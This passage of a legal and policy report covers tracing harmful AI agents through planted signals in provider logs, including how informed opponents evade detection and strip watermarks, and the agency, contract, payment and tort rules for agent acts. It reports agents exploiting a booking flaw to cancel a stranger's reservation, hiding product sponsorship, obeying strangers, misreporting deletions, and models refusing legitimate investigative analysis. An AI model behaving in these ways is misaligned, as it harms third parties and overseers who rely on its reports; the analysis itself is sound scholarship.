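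| Setting | Properties required | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Found when an opponent rewrites inputs | Found when the opponent also knows the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

In these tests, the method works well against someone who isn't trying to avoid it, but poorly in conversations with an informed opponent. Many scams take place in conversations. The method held up better on web pages because a page repeats its purpose in its headings, menus and text.

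Planting more properties makes detection harder to avoid. In a separate test with nine properties, the informed opponent reduced recovery in conversations only to 84.7%, and the rewriting destroyed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages. A scammer's agent needs those details to do its job, and this is the researchers' main argument that avoiding detection makes the agent less useful. However, the researchers detected every marked conversation in that test before any rewriting, so they probably used a lenient threshold that would also produce more false matches.

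The figures for web pages and hacking exercises may overstate the method's accuracy. The marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text, and the researchers did not compare examples of equal length. The conversations were synthetic, and real customers may write less predictably. With only 150 unmarked hacking sessions, one false match changes the false-match rate by about 0.7 percentage points.

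### How many accounts would match by mistake

A false-match rate of 1.5% sounds low until a provider applies it to everyone who was using its models at the time. Chocron and colleagues also report a stricter setting for conversations, with nine planted properties of which six must be present. It finds 79.0% of marked conversations and wrongly matches 0.20% of unmarked ones. Suppose that a provider has 10,000 sessions active in the time window and that one of them is the agent's. The expected numbers of matches are:

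- right session: 1 × 0.790 = 0.79
- wrong sessions: 9,999 × 0.0020 ≈ 20

The provider would have about 20 wrong accounts for each possible right one, or slightly fewer if some of the sessions share an account. On average, about 4% of the matches would be correct. Providers unconnected to the agent would return wrong accounts too, so if the authorised body asked five providers of this size, it would get about 100 wrong accounts.

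To rule out more wrong accounts, the body could run a second round, choosing a new random set of properties, sending the agent another message and keeping only the accounts that match both times. If errors in the two rounds are independent, the chance that the right account remains is 0.79 × 0.79, or 62%, and the expected number of wrong accounts is 9,999 × 0.002 × 0.002, or 0.04. With three rounds, the body could accept any account that matched at least twice, which would make it less likely to exclude the right one.

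| Rule | Chance of keeping the right account | Expected wrong accounts | Share of remaining accounts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 79% | 20 | 4% |
| Match in both of two rounds | 62% | 0.04 | 94% |
| Match in at least two of three rounds | 89% | 0.12 | 88% |

Assuming that the rounds are independent is optimistic. A company whose agent handles complaints all day might match a message from an angry customer in the first round and another in the second. If one in ten of the wrong accounts matched again for reasons like this, two would remain after the second round, and only about a quarter of the remaining accounts would be right. More sessions also leave more wrong accounts. With a million sessions in the window, even two fully independent rounds would leave four.

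A long random code avoids most of this trouble because it will almost never appear in an unrelated session by chance. For properties of meaning, a match from a single round is a good reason to preserve an account's records and try again, but not to suspend the account or name its holder.

### Where the search fails

Chocron and colleagues exclude agents whose models run entirely on the user's own machines, since no provider has a record of them. This is a large exception. Hugging Face ran a model this way while investigating the break-in. The commercial models it tried first refused to analyse the attack logs because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. It noted with approval that none of the data left its systems. Someone running a harmful agent the same way would also leave no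 log with a model provider.

The method also relies on the provider to search honestly and offers no protection against one that falsely reports no match. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was the provider, the deployer and the user, so it would have been searching for evidence against itself, although it did come forward.

Even an honest provider can search only what it has kept. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider does not store their prompts. Searching by meaning also requires the provider to keep material for the classifier, and the researchers envisage keeping it only for a short time. If a victim takes weeks to find an authorised body willing to help, the material may already have been deleted.

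Finally, the search leads only to an account, so the earlier difficulties with shared and stolen keys remain. The account may also belong to a service that resells access to other companies' models. The reseller would then have to find the customer, and it may keep fewer records than the model provider.

Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary investigation can already solve individual cases by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders, but they expect it to be too slow for the number of incidents that agents will cause. In Shambaugh's case, such an investigation would have begun with GitHub, which might have had an email or network address for the agent's account.

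### Why a watermark isn't enough

A text watermark slightly favours certain words as a model generates text, creating a pattern that a detector can later recognise. These patterns are often fragile, and paraphrasing the text with another model can remove them.

Chocron and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a watermark can at best show which model produced a text, and thousands of customers may use the same model. If the attack on Shambaugh had carried a watermark, he might have learned which company to approach, but the company would still have had to work out which customer was responsible. The signal Chocron and colleagues use instead goes into the agent and on to the provider's logs, where each call is already linked to an account.

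This objection is slightly too strong, because a provider could in principle give each account its own pattern, and a post of 1,100 words might be long enough to carry one. But many of the actions that people would want to trace, such as a command to cancel a reservation, contain hardly any text.

### Unmasking the account

After a match, the provider still holds the user's name. OpenAI's law enforcement policy (OpenAI, 2025) requires a subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent before the company discloses user data to US authorities, except in emergencies. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland deal with its Irish company, which operates under Irish law, so an investigator abroad may first have to work out which company to ask.

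Under the Stored Communications Act, a US law from 1986, authorities can generally get a subscriber's name and payment details with a subpoena but need a warrant for the contents of messages. Congress wrote the law with email and remote data storage in mind, and it is unclear how far the Act covers what people type to an AI model. The Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* describes the law on access to such records as unsettled.

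Investigators have already tried something close to the search that Chocron and colleagues propose. In October 2025 Forbes reported what it called the first known federal warrant asking OpenAI for user data, though Pfefferkorn (2025) cautions in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that earlier ones may still be under seal. According to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*, the suspected administrator of a child abuse website had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT. The government then asked OpenAI for records of the user who had entered the prompts, which seemed unrelated to the crimes. Investigators started from text the suspect had told them about and did not plant anything.

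Searching every session in a time window raises a harder constitutional question. The closest analogy is the geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify the phones that were near a certain place at a certain time. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) discusses *United States v. Chatrie*, a robbery case that the US Supreme Court decided on 29 June 2026. As the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) explains, the Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's location history from a third party. It sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether this warrant was reasonable.

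*Chatrie* concerned phone locations, so it does not settle the law on AI logs, but those logs can be at least as revealing. Pfefferkorn (2026) points out that a model becomes more useful as it remembers more about its user, which also makes the company's log more valuable to the police. One advantage of Chocron and colleagues' method is that the provider would return only the matching accounts. But if 20 of every 21 matches were wrong, a warrant to name them all would expose many uninvolved people to find one suspect. A court might reasonably insist on a second round before issuing one.

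Private victims can't obtain warrants, but in the United States they can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for a subpoena that requires a platform or provider to identify the defendant. When the dispute is about anonymous speech, many courts first ask the victim to provide evidence that the claim has merit and to try to notify the speaker. It is unclear how this protection would apply to someone who says their agent wrote the post without their involvement. In England, a court can make a Norwich Pharmacal order, which requires a company innocently involved in someone else's wrongdoing to reveal who the wrongdoer was.

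Notifying account holders is an important safeguard because it lets them object. An open letter from the digital rights group EFF describes how the US Department of Homeland Security sent Meta a subpoena in September 2025 to identify the people behind Instagram accounts that tracked immigration enforcement. The users challenged the subpoena in court, and the department withdrew it before a judge ruled. Chocron and colleagues propose that the provider keep each request secret from the account holder, since a scammer who is warned could disappear. The provider could keep the search secret and still notify the account holder before disclosing a name, unless a court orders otherwise.

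An official could also misuse the method to find out who reads a particular page. If a government placed a unique string on a page about a protest and asked providers which accounts had received it, it would get a list of people whose agents had visited the page, even if none of them had done anything wrong. Chocron and colleagues would require providers to check that each request has a legitimate basis, limit the number of requests and log them for audit. Those checks would offer little protection if the same government decided which requests were legitimate, so an independent court would be a better judge.

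## When an agent's act binds its user

Suppose an online shop has shipped a laptop and knows its customer's name, address and card number. The customer then says that an AI agent placed the order and ignored the budget. The shop now needs a legal rule that binds the customer to the agent's purchase, because more tracing would only identify a customer it already knows. For human representatives, that rule comes from agency law, which determines when one person's act binds another.

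Suppose a user says "Buy me a laptop for under $1,000" and the agent orders one for $1,400. The rules are easiest to follow if we first consider a human assistant making the same purchase.

### If a human assistant had bought the laptop

American courts often start from the rules in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of judge-made law by judges, lawyers and academics. Courts frequently follow it, though they don't have to. Under its definition, agency begins when one person, the principal, shows that they want another person to act on their behalf and under their control, and the other person agrees. Here the user asked for a laptop, the assistant agreed to buy it, and the user could change the instructions or cancel the purchase. The assistant is therefore the user's legal agent, and their messages would prove it.

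Payment alone does not create an agency relationship. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a case in which a company paid a website operator $8,000 in sponsorship. The court did not hold the company responsible for what the operator published, because the sponsorship agreement gave the company no right to control the site.

A legal agent has actual authority to do something if, at the time, they reasonably believe that the principal wants it done. An assistant told to spend under $1,000 can't reasonably believe that the user wants to spend $1,400. Most instructions leave the agent more discretion. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine an assistant who has to get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx when other services would have cost $100 or $75. Since the boss stressed the urgency and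 didn't mention cost, the assistant probably had authority to choose FedEx.

A court would need the whole conversation between the user and the assistant to decide whether the assistant had actual authority to buy the laptop. A screenshot of only the first message could mislead the court if the user had added an hour later, "Go higher if you have to."

Even without actual authority, the assistant may have apparent authority, which depends on what the user led the shop to believe. If the user had told the shop, "My assistant will pick out a laptop, please charge my account," the shop could reasonably have accepted the $1,400 order, and the user would have to pay despite the private limit. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), which DeMott discusses, a record company secretly told its representative to hire singers only if their pay depended on ticket revenue, but the representative promised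 them ordinary, unconditional fees. The company had to honour the promises because nothing about the job would have alerted a singer to the limit.

The shop can't rely on the assistant's word alone. DeMott contrasts Kidd with a 2006 case in which a man bought scrap railcars using an email address at a company's domain. His cheque for $115,757.36 bounced, and the seller sued the company. The court held that the email address showed some connection with the company but not permission to buy railcars for it. A business that gives an AI agent an email account might make the same argument.

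For apparent authority, then, the shop's records matter more than the assistant's. They would include any message from the user, the user's account settings and any delegation credential the shop checked. If the credential showed a $1,000 limit, the shop could hardly claim it believed the assistant was authorized to spend $1,400.

If the assistant seemed to be buying the laptop for themselves, and the shop didn't know they were acting for someone else, the user is an undisclosed principal. American Law Institute rules prevent an undisclosed principal from relying on secret limits on the assistant's authority that the shop would not have expected had it known about the principal. This matters for AI agents that carry no identifier, because people could otherwise hide an agent's role and then use its private instructions to escape their bargains.

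The user can also approve the purchase afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Saying "Fine, I'll keep it" would be enough. Unpacking the laptop and using it for a month might also be enough, provided the user knew the price. The user has to accept or reject the whole deal and can't keep the laptop while offering to pay $1,000. The useful records would be the order confirmation, the user's messages after it arrived and the date they set up the laptop.

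Finally, legal agents owe their principals duties to stay within their authority, follow lawful instructions and act loyally, which includes not taking secret benefits from the other side. These duties mainly affect claims between the user and the assistant. An assistant who overspent might have to compensate the user for the loss. If the shop had secretly paid the assistant a commission, the user could claim it and might be able to cancel the sale. The best evidence would be the payment records of the shop and the assistant.

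An AI agent can favour a seller without taking a bribe. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites a study of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. If an AI agent chose the $1,400 laptop because it was sponsored, its conversation with the user might not show that. To prove it, the user would need the developer's instructions to the model and the developer's contract with the shop.

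### Why a program is not a legal agent

All these rules assume that the assistant is a person. The Restatement's official commentary explicitly excludes software: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them" (quoted in Kolt, 2026, *Governing AI Agents*). Kleinberger (2011) takes the same position in a textbook and adds that a program cannot be a legal agent even when it serves as an intermediary.

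A legal agent must be able to hold rights and owe obligations. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains that a child can be a legal agent, and can even make a contract for an adult that the child couldn't make on their own behalf. A company can also be a legal agent. A program can't agree to act for anyone, own money or answer a lawsuit, so in DeMott's view the law treats it like a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine.

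The words "at present" allow for a different rule later. Kolt also points out that the commentary cites only one article in support and ignores earlier scholars who disagreed. But Kolt accepts that the apparent consensus is still against treating AI agents as legal agents, so a shop suing today would probably need a different argument.

### The tool view and the agency view

On the tool view, the shop can say that the user ordered the laptop through software. The user chose the agent, gave it a task and let it send orders. A contract depends mainly on how the other side would reasonably understand what it receives, and the shop received an ordinary order for a $1,400 laptop. The user's private budget matters no more than it would if the user had clicked the wrong button.

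On the agency view, a court would treat the AI agent's purchase like one made by the human assistant. It would ask whether the agent had actual authority to make the purchase, whether the user had made the agent appear to have that authority, and whether the user had ratified the purchase. If none of these was true, the user would owe the shop nothing under the contract.

The two views often lead to the same result:

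| What the AI agent does | Tool view | Agency view |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a laptop for $950 | The user must pay | The user must pay, because the agent had actual authority |
| Spends $1,400 through a shop account that the user set up for it without a limit | The user must pay | The user must probably pay, because the agent had apparent authority |
| Opens its own account, says it is acting for the user and orders the $1,400 laptop on credit | The user must pay, if the shop can prove whose agent it was | The user probably owes nothing, because the shop relied only on the agent's word |
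| Orders the $1,400 laptop after the shop has checked a credential with a $1,000 limit | The order is the user's, but the user may escape under the law of mistake | The user owes nothing unless they ratify the purchase |

The differences matter most when an agent does something nobody expected. DeMott writes that a malfunction has the same consequences for the user even if neither the user nor the designer foresaw it. The user bears the risk unless some other rule, such as the law of mistake, releases them. On the agency view, a more surprising act is less likely to be within the agent's authority, so more of the risk passes to the shop.

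A human assistant who acted without authority might owe the shop damages, because people who claim to act for a principal generally promise, by implication, that they have authority. An AI agent has no money, so the shop would bear the loss even though it didn't choose the agent or write its instructions. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, objects that agency law stops being useful here because it assumes that the agent can bear responsibility for acts outside its authority.

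Under the agency view, a user could also let an agent make hundreds of risky offers, ratify the profitable ones and disown the rest as unauthorised. Desai and Riedl warn that third parties could never rely on agents if principals could pick and choose like this. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that people should not escape the consequences of their choices by using agents. That reasoning supports holding the user liable in most cases, whichever view a court adopts.

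Supporters of the agency view reply that tools don't interpret instructions. Among the scholars Kolt cites, Matthew Scherer argues that agency law already expects agents to use discretion and sometimes to depart from what the principal wanted. Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggest that the case for agency law grows stronger as software becomes more autonomous. Shawn Bayern, by contrast, thinks agency law needlessly complicates the response to unexpected acts by algorithms.

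Courts have had few chances to adopt or reject the tool view. In a 2024 case from British Columbia that Desai and Riedl recount, Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It did not decide whether the chatbot had made a contract, so the case supports the tool view only indirectly.

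The tool view is the better account of current American law. Its weakness is the case in the last row of the table, where the shop knew about the limit. A court would have little reason to protect the shop in that case, and agency law directly explains why the user shouldn't have to pay.

### Laws written for automated contracts

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) is a template for state laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to records without a person reviewing each step. DeMott explains that the name doesn't make it a legal agent. The Act's official commentary describes it as the tool of the person using it.

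Three sections would affect the laptop purchase:

- Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The shop can prove this in any way, including by showing that its login or other security procedure worked. The official commentary counts the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own.
- Section 10 gives some relief for mistakes. Someone who makes an error while dealing with a shop's automated system can avoid the transaction if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The person must promptly report it, return what they received and not have benefited from it.
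- Section 14 allows two electronic agents to form a contract. In the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, that state's version, this holds "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did or the terms they produced.

Under Section 14, a contract can exist even if the user never saw the order. Section 9 probably attributes the order to the user if the shop can link the agent to them. The shop's main evidence would be its records of the login and the order, and the user could respond with evidence that someone had stolen the password. Attribution doesn't by itself settle whether the user has to pay, because Section 9 leaves the order's effect to the circumstances and other law.

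Section 10 gives relief for an error that an individual makes when dealing with someone else's program, such as a shopper typing "11" instead of "1" into a shop's automated order form. It doesn't cover an overspend by the shopper's own program, which the Act leaves to the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake. American courts usually let a party escape a contract because of its own mistake only if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, had a serious effect, and was not a risk that party had to bear. The other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcement must be grossly unfair. A $400 overspend at a normal price would rarely meet this test.

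The Act's drafters foresaw software that could learn and change its own instructions, and they suggested in the official comments that courts might then interpret "electronic agent" to reflect these new abilities. They didn't explain what that would mean for unexpected purchases. An AI agent easily fits the existing definition, so a court could apply the Act without answering that question.

Under the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN), a federal law passed in 2000, a contract doesn't lose its legal effect merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN contains no test for legal attribution, so a court would turn to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) in most states and to New York's own law in that state.

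A more recent text, the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), deals directly with unexpected acts. It comes from the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which writes model laws that countries can enact. According to the UN Information Service (2024), UNCITRAL adopted it in July 2024 with international contracts, AI and machine-to-machine transactions in mind. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on it that December.

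UNCITRAL's Article 7 first applies any procedure that the parties to a contract have agreed on. For example, a shop and a regular business customer might agree that an order belongs to the customer only if it was signed with a particular key. Without such an agreement, the article attributes an automated system's action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected outcome is not, on its own, a reason to deny attribution. Applied to the laptop example, these provisions treat the system as its user's tool.

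Article 8 provides a narrow exception. The other party can't rely on an action if the person the law attributes it to could not reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew or should have known that the person didn't expect it. If the shop saw an ordinary order for $1,400, it had no reason to suspect anything, and the user would have to pay. If it had checked a credential with a $1,000 limit, it should have realised that the user didn't expect the purchase. The user would still have to show that they could not reasonably have expected the agent to overspend, which would be hard if its earlier orders showed that it had done so before.

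This compromise is sensible because it keeps the user responsible for ordinary surprises but stops the shop from exploiting a surprise it could see. It also gives users a reason to publish their agents' limits and shops a reason to read them. However, a model law has no force until a country enacts it, which is likely to take time. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, part of a joint project with UNCITRAL, is meant to give businesses contract terms to use in the meantime. Such terms may suit companies that trade regularly, but an individual buying a laptop would normally have to accept the shop's terms.

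### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Under Article 8, the result may depend on what the shop knew. If the shop also uses a program, it isn't obvious whose knowledge counts. Singapore's highest court faced a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute about cryptocurrency trades that no human had reviewed.

Quoine ran an exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program. In April 2017 Quoine failed to update some of its systems, which cut off price data from other markets and left very few orders on the exchange. B2C2's program no longer had enough information to calculate a price, so it used a fallback price its programmer had set, about 10 bitcoin for one ether, or roughly 250 times the market rate. Meanwhile, Quoine's software was automatically closing the positions of two customers who had traded with borrowed money. It bought ether for them at the best price available,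 which was B2C2's. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the two customers had been mistaken and B2C2 had known it. Since programs had made the contracts, the court had to decide whose knowledge and beliefs to consider.

Four of the five judges looked to what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always responded the same way to the same input. They asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of such a buyer. They answered no to both questions. They also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms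 of the contracts. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract.

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have allowed the reversal. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning about the trades. Anyone who saw a price 250 times the market rate would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's test is awkward for AI agents. Suppose a shop's pricing program lists a $1,400 laptop for $14 by mistake and a user's agent buys it. No programmer chose that purchase. The agent's developer may never have thought about laptops, and the user may have been asleep. A court that looked only at what the developer and user knew beforehand might find that nobody knew about the mistake, even though any human shopper would have noticed it.

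The user's instruction could change the result. "Find me a good deal" is innocent, but "Look for pricing errors and buy before the shop notices" is strong evidence that the user intended to exploit a pricing error. The agent's log might also contain a note that the price looked wrong. On the agency view, that note could count against the user, because the law often treats what a legal agent knows as known to the principal. On the tool view, a program doesn't know anything in the legal sense, so the note would matter only if the user had read it or should have.

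Mance's approach would be easier to apply to AI agents, because a court could judge the price without reconstructing anyone's state of mind months earlier. But it would give traders less certainty, because extreme prices are sometimes genuine, and a party that regretted a deal could argue that any reasonable person would have known it was a mistake.

### Getting the money back from the bank

A user who can't persuade the shop to take back the laptop may ask the bank to reverse the payment. Whether the bank does so is a separate question from whether the contract is valid. The bank can refund the payment and leave the shop free to sue for the price, or refuse a refund even if the contract is invalid.

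For American consumers who pay by debit card or directly from a bank account, the main rules are in Regulation E. If a payment was "unauthorised" and the customer reports it promptly, the bank must refund most or all of it. To count as unauthorised, the payment must meet three conditions:

1. Someone other than the consumer started it.
2. That person had no actual authority to do so.
3. The consumer received no benefit from it.

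The laptop purchase probably fails the first condition. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. If the agent is the user's tool, the user started the payment.

Treating the agent as an assistant doesn't help the user. The assistant had no actual authority to spend $1,400, but Regulation E's definition of an unauthorized transfer excludes payments by someone to whom the consumer gave the card or login. According to its official commentary, a consumer who gives a card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable if that person spends more than the consumer allowed, unless the consumer has told the bank that the person no longer has permission. The same exclusion could apply if the user gave their card details to a company that runs the agent. If the laptop has arrived, the user has probably also received a benefit, which would be another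 reason not to count the payment as unauthorized.

A purchase by the user's own agent is unlikely to be unauthorised under Regulation E merely because it exceeded the user's budget. It is more likely to be unauthorised if a thief used the card details, and the question is harder to judge if a stranger hijacked the agent. To stop future payments, a user should notify the bank as well as the agent, and keep a timestamped copy of the notice.

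For credit cards, a different American law, the Truth in Lending Act, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised only if someone other than the cardholder used the card without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. A shop that sees the right card details and delivery address may reasonably believe that the agent has permission. The cardholder can also dispute a charge if the shop sends the wrong goods or none at all, but that wouldn't cover the correct laptop bought at a price the agent accepted.

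In the European Union, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. If the customer denies authorising a payment, the bank must show that it checked the customer's credentials, and a record that someone used the card or login correctly is not always enough to prove authorisation. This makes it easier for a European user to argue that they never consented to spend $1,400. The bank could reply that the user consented by connecting the agent to the account, or was grossly negligent in sharing the login. The user's argument is much weaker if they personally approved the exact amount in the banking app. The signed payment mandates described earlier could provide similar evidence of consent.

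European consumers can usually return goods bought online within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so there is often no need to decide what the agent was allowed to spend.

Businesses generally have less protection. Regulation E doesn't cover company accounts. For many business transfers in the United States, a bank can treat a payment order as the customer's if the bank acted in good faith and followed a reasonable security procedure that the customer had agreed to. A company that gives an agent its payment credentials would therefore have trouble recovering the money if the agent overpaid, so it should ask the bank to enforce a spending limit.

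### Whether agency law fits

Few scholars in this debate are asking courts to declare AI agents legal agents today. They disagree mostly about whether a body of law designed for people can help govern software that does similar work.

Kolt argues that agency law can help guide AI agents because they raise the same problem as human agents. Users delegate tasks because they don't want to specify every step, so their agents have to use discretion. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without saying which products it may sell or how it may advertise them. Agency law has long dealt with incomplete instructions. Under its rules, agents should interpret them reasonably, ask for clarification in some circumstances and put the principal's interests first. Kolt uses these rules to identify what AI agents should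 do and does not claim that they already apply to AI agents as law.

Anyone who adopts this approach must explain how to enforce the duties. Kolt concedes that the usual methods may fail, since an AI agent doesn't respond to a fine as a person would and may act too quickly for its user to supervise. Developers can still treat a duty to ask about ambiguous instructions as a design requirement, but if the agent failed to meet it, a court would have to enforce it against the developer or user.

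Desai and Riedl share the starting point but put more trust in engineering. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid. Since software can't consent or fear a lawsuit, they would control it through the interfaces that connect it to shops and banks, and through training that makes it act in its user's interests. A shop has to cooperate for a purchase to go through, so it can demand proof of who the buyer is and what the agent may spend. A human agent can lie about both, so an AI agent could be more reliable in this respect.

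This would work well for the $1,400 laptop if the shop required a spending limit and checked it. But the shop has little reason to do so if it profits from the larger sale, and an agent that logs in with its user's password may look like an ordinary customer. A business may also leave out a check it should have built, as happened with the gym's booking interface. Desai and Riedl show that businesses can build better controls than the law provides for human agents, but agency law, or something like it, would still have to deal with transactions where businesses hadn't built them.

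Cheong and colleagues are much more sceptical. They argue that agency law assumes one identifiable principal and one agent, while a model's trainer, the company hosting it, the developer and the user all influence what an AI agent does. They add that AI agents can't reliably perform a legal agent's duties. A legal agent is supposed to tell its principal important facts, for example, but in one study they cite, models underestimated how much computing they would use for coding tasks, and the amount varied by up to 30 times between runs of the same task. Other studies found AI agents that obeyed strangers or reported deleting information that they still had. Finally, agency law relies on people's fear of losing money, reputation or freedom, and software has none of these.

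The argument about duties convincingly explains why a user shouldn't expect an AI agent to be loyal in the way a lawyer must be, but it is weaker against the rules that protect third parties. A shop can rely on apparent authority even when a human agent is careless or dishonest, because the rule depends on what the principal led the shop to believe. Cheong and colleagues also acknowledge that human agency often involves companies and sub-agents, and that the law examines each relationship separately. Courts might do the same with the companies behind an AI agent, although separating their influence would be harder.

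Liability can also influence those companies even if it can't influence the software. Cheong and colleagues accept this but warn that it may be very hard to prove which company caused a particular failure. They suggest shifting the burden of proof to companies that control the evidence, or making them liable for certain harms without proof of fault.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier paper with a similar argument, considers who the legal agent might be if the software can't be one. When a traveller uses an airline's own AI agent to book a flight, the agent acts for the airline and the traveller is the third party. The paper contrasts this with an imaginary literary agency, LitAI, which uses AI agents to pitch new authors' books to publishers. The company is the author's legal agent, and it uses the software to do the job.

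The same reasoning could apply to a company that offers to buy laptops for its customers. Unlike its software, the company can agree to act for the user, owe duties of care and loyalty, and pay for an overspend. The user would still have to pay the shop if the company had apparent authority, but could then try to recover the loss from the company. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that providers can use their terms of service to narrow these duties and limit what customers can claim. Cheong and colleagues want companies to state plainly when a product called an "agent" doesn't come with a legal agent's duties. Someone who runs free software at home, as Andrew did, may have no such company to recover the loss from.

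## Answering for harm to others

The rules on authority help a shop that has dealt with a user's agent. They don't help the gym member whom Andrew's agent removed from the waitlist, because that member made no agreement with Andrew and never relied on anything the agent said. A stranger in this position has to turn to tort law, the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause outside a contract. There are three main routes to compensation, and each depends on different records:

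| Route | What the injured person must prove | Who usually pays | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone failed to take reasonable care and this caused the harm | The user or deployer, sometimes the developer | Instructions, settings, warnings and approvals |
| Vicarious liability | An employee committed a wrong while doing their job | The employer | The task and the steps that followed from it |
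| Product liability | A product had a defect and the defect caused the harm | The product's maker | Software version, test results and reports of similar failures |

### Negligence

In California, people are generally responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to a California Legislature analysis. Other common-law systems have similar rules. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable person would have been, and caused a kind of harm that the law compensates.

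When an AI agent causes harm, the court looks at the choices people made about the agent. A user decides what to ask for, which accounts to connect and whether to check the agent's work. A deployer decides how much to test the agent and which actions need approval. *Agentic AI*, a guide by the Australian law firm Mallesons, predicts that courts will consider the safeguards and the amount of human oversight. It warns that replacing a human with an agent without appropriate testing could be negligent. The firm knew of no Australian case about an AI agent's acts.

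Whether Andrew was careless would depend partly on what he already knew. If he knew when he asked about the waitlist that his agent had already exploited one flaw in the booking system, he had reason to expect it might exploit another. A careful person would then have told it to ask before changing anything. If he didn't know, or if the agent cancelled the reservation before he asked, the stranger would have to argue that it was careless to give the agent access to the gym's system at all. The WhatsApp thread should show what the agent had told him and when.

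The stranger would also have to prove a loss. They were first on a waitlist and might never have got into the class, so the booking company's records would need to show whether a place came free. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares uncertainty about causation in AI cases to medical malpractice, where a doctor's mistake may have prevented a recovery that was never certain. Courts have long dealt with such cases, some by compensating the patient for the lost chance and others by requiring proof that the patient would probably have recovered.

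Even with that proof, the claim would probably fail. A missed gym class is neither an injury nor property damage, and courts rarely award negligence damages for purely financial loss, let alone for inconvenience. The stranger might do better to complain to the gym under their membership contract.

For more serious harm, the main difficulty may be proving carelessness. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that people suing an AI company would probably have to show that it was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is harder while standards of reasonable AI safety are still emerging. Anat Lior, another law professor, pointed out that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself. For example, if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may not need to examine the car's data. This inference helps less when several parties could have prevented the harm.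 The cancellation suggests that somebody was careless, but it could have been Andrew, the maker of his agent or the company that left cancellations unprotected.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*) has restricted the defence that nobody told an AI agent to do what it did. Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

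In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), Krell, who introduced the bill, refers to cases in which AI coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. The law is much broader, covering a business that runs a buying agent and, as worded, a private person who runs one at home.

AB 316 does not make anyone liable who would not otherwise be. The injured person still has to prove a case, and the law firm Baker McKenzie notes that defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A user can't argue that the agent decided by itself to cancel a booking, but can argue that no reasonable person could have foreseen that it would cancel a stranger's booking. The same log might support both arguments. The second argument fails if the user had seen the agent do something similar or had ignored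 the developer's warnings. AB 316 therefore puts the focus on what the defendant knew or should have known, which was already central to negligence.

### Vicarious liability

If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist while making a delivery, the driver's employer has to pay even if it trained and supervised the driver well. The cyclist must prove that the driver was careless and was doing the job at the time, but doesn't have to prove that the employer did anything wrong. A similar rule for AI agents would help injured strangers who can't find out how a company tested or supervised its software.

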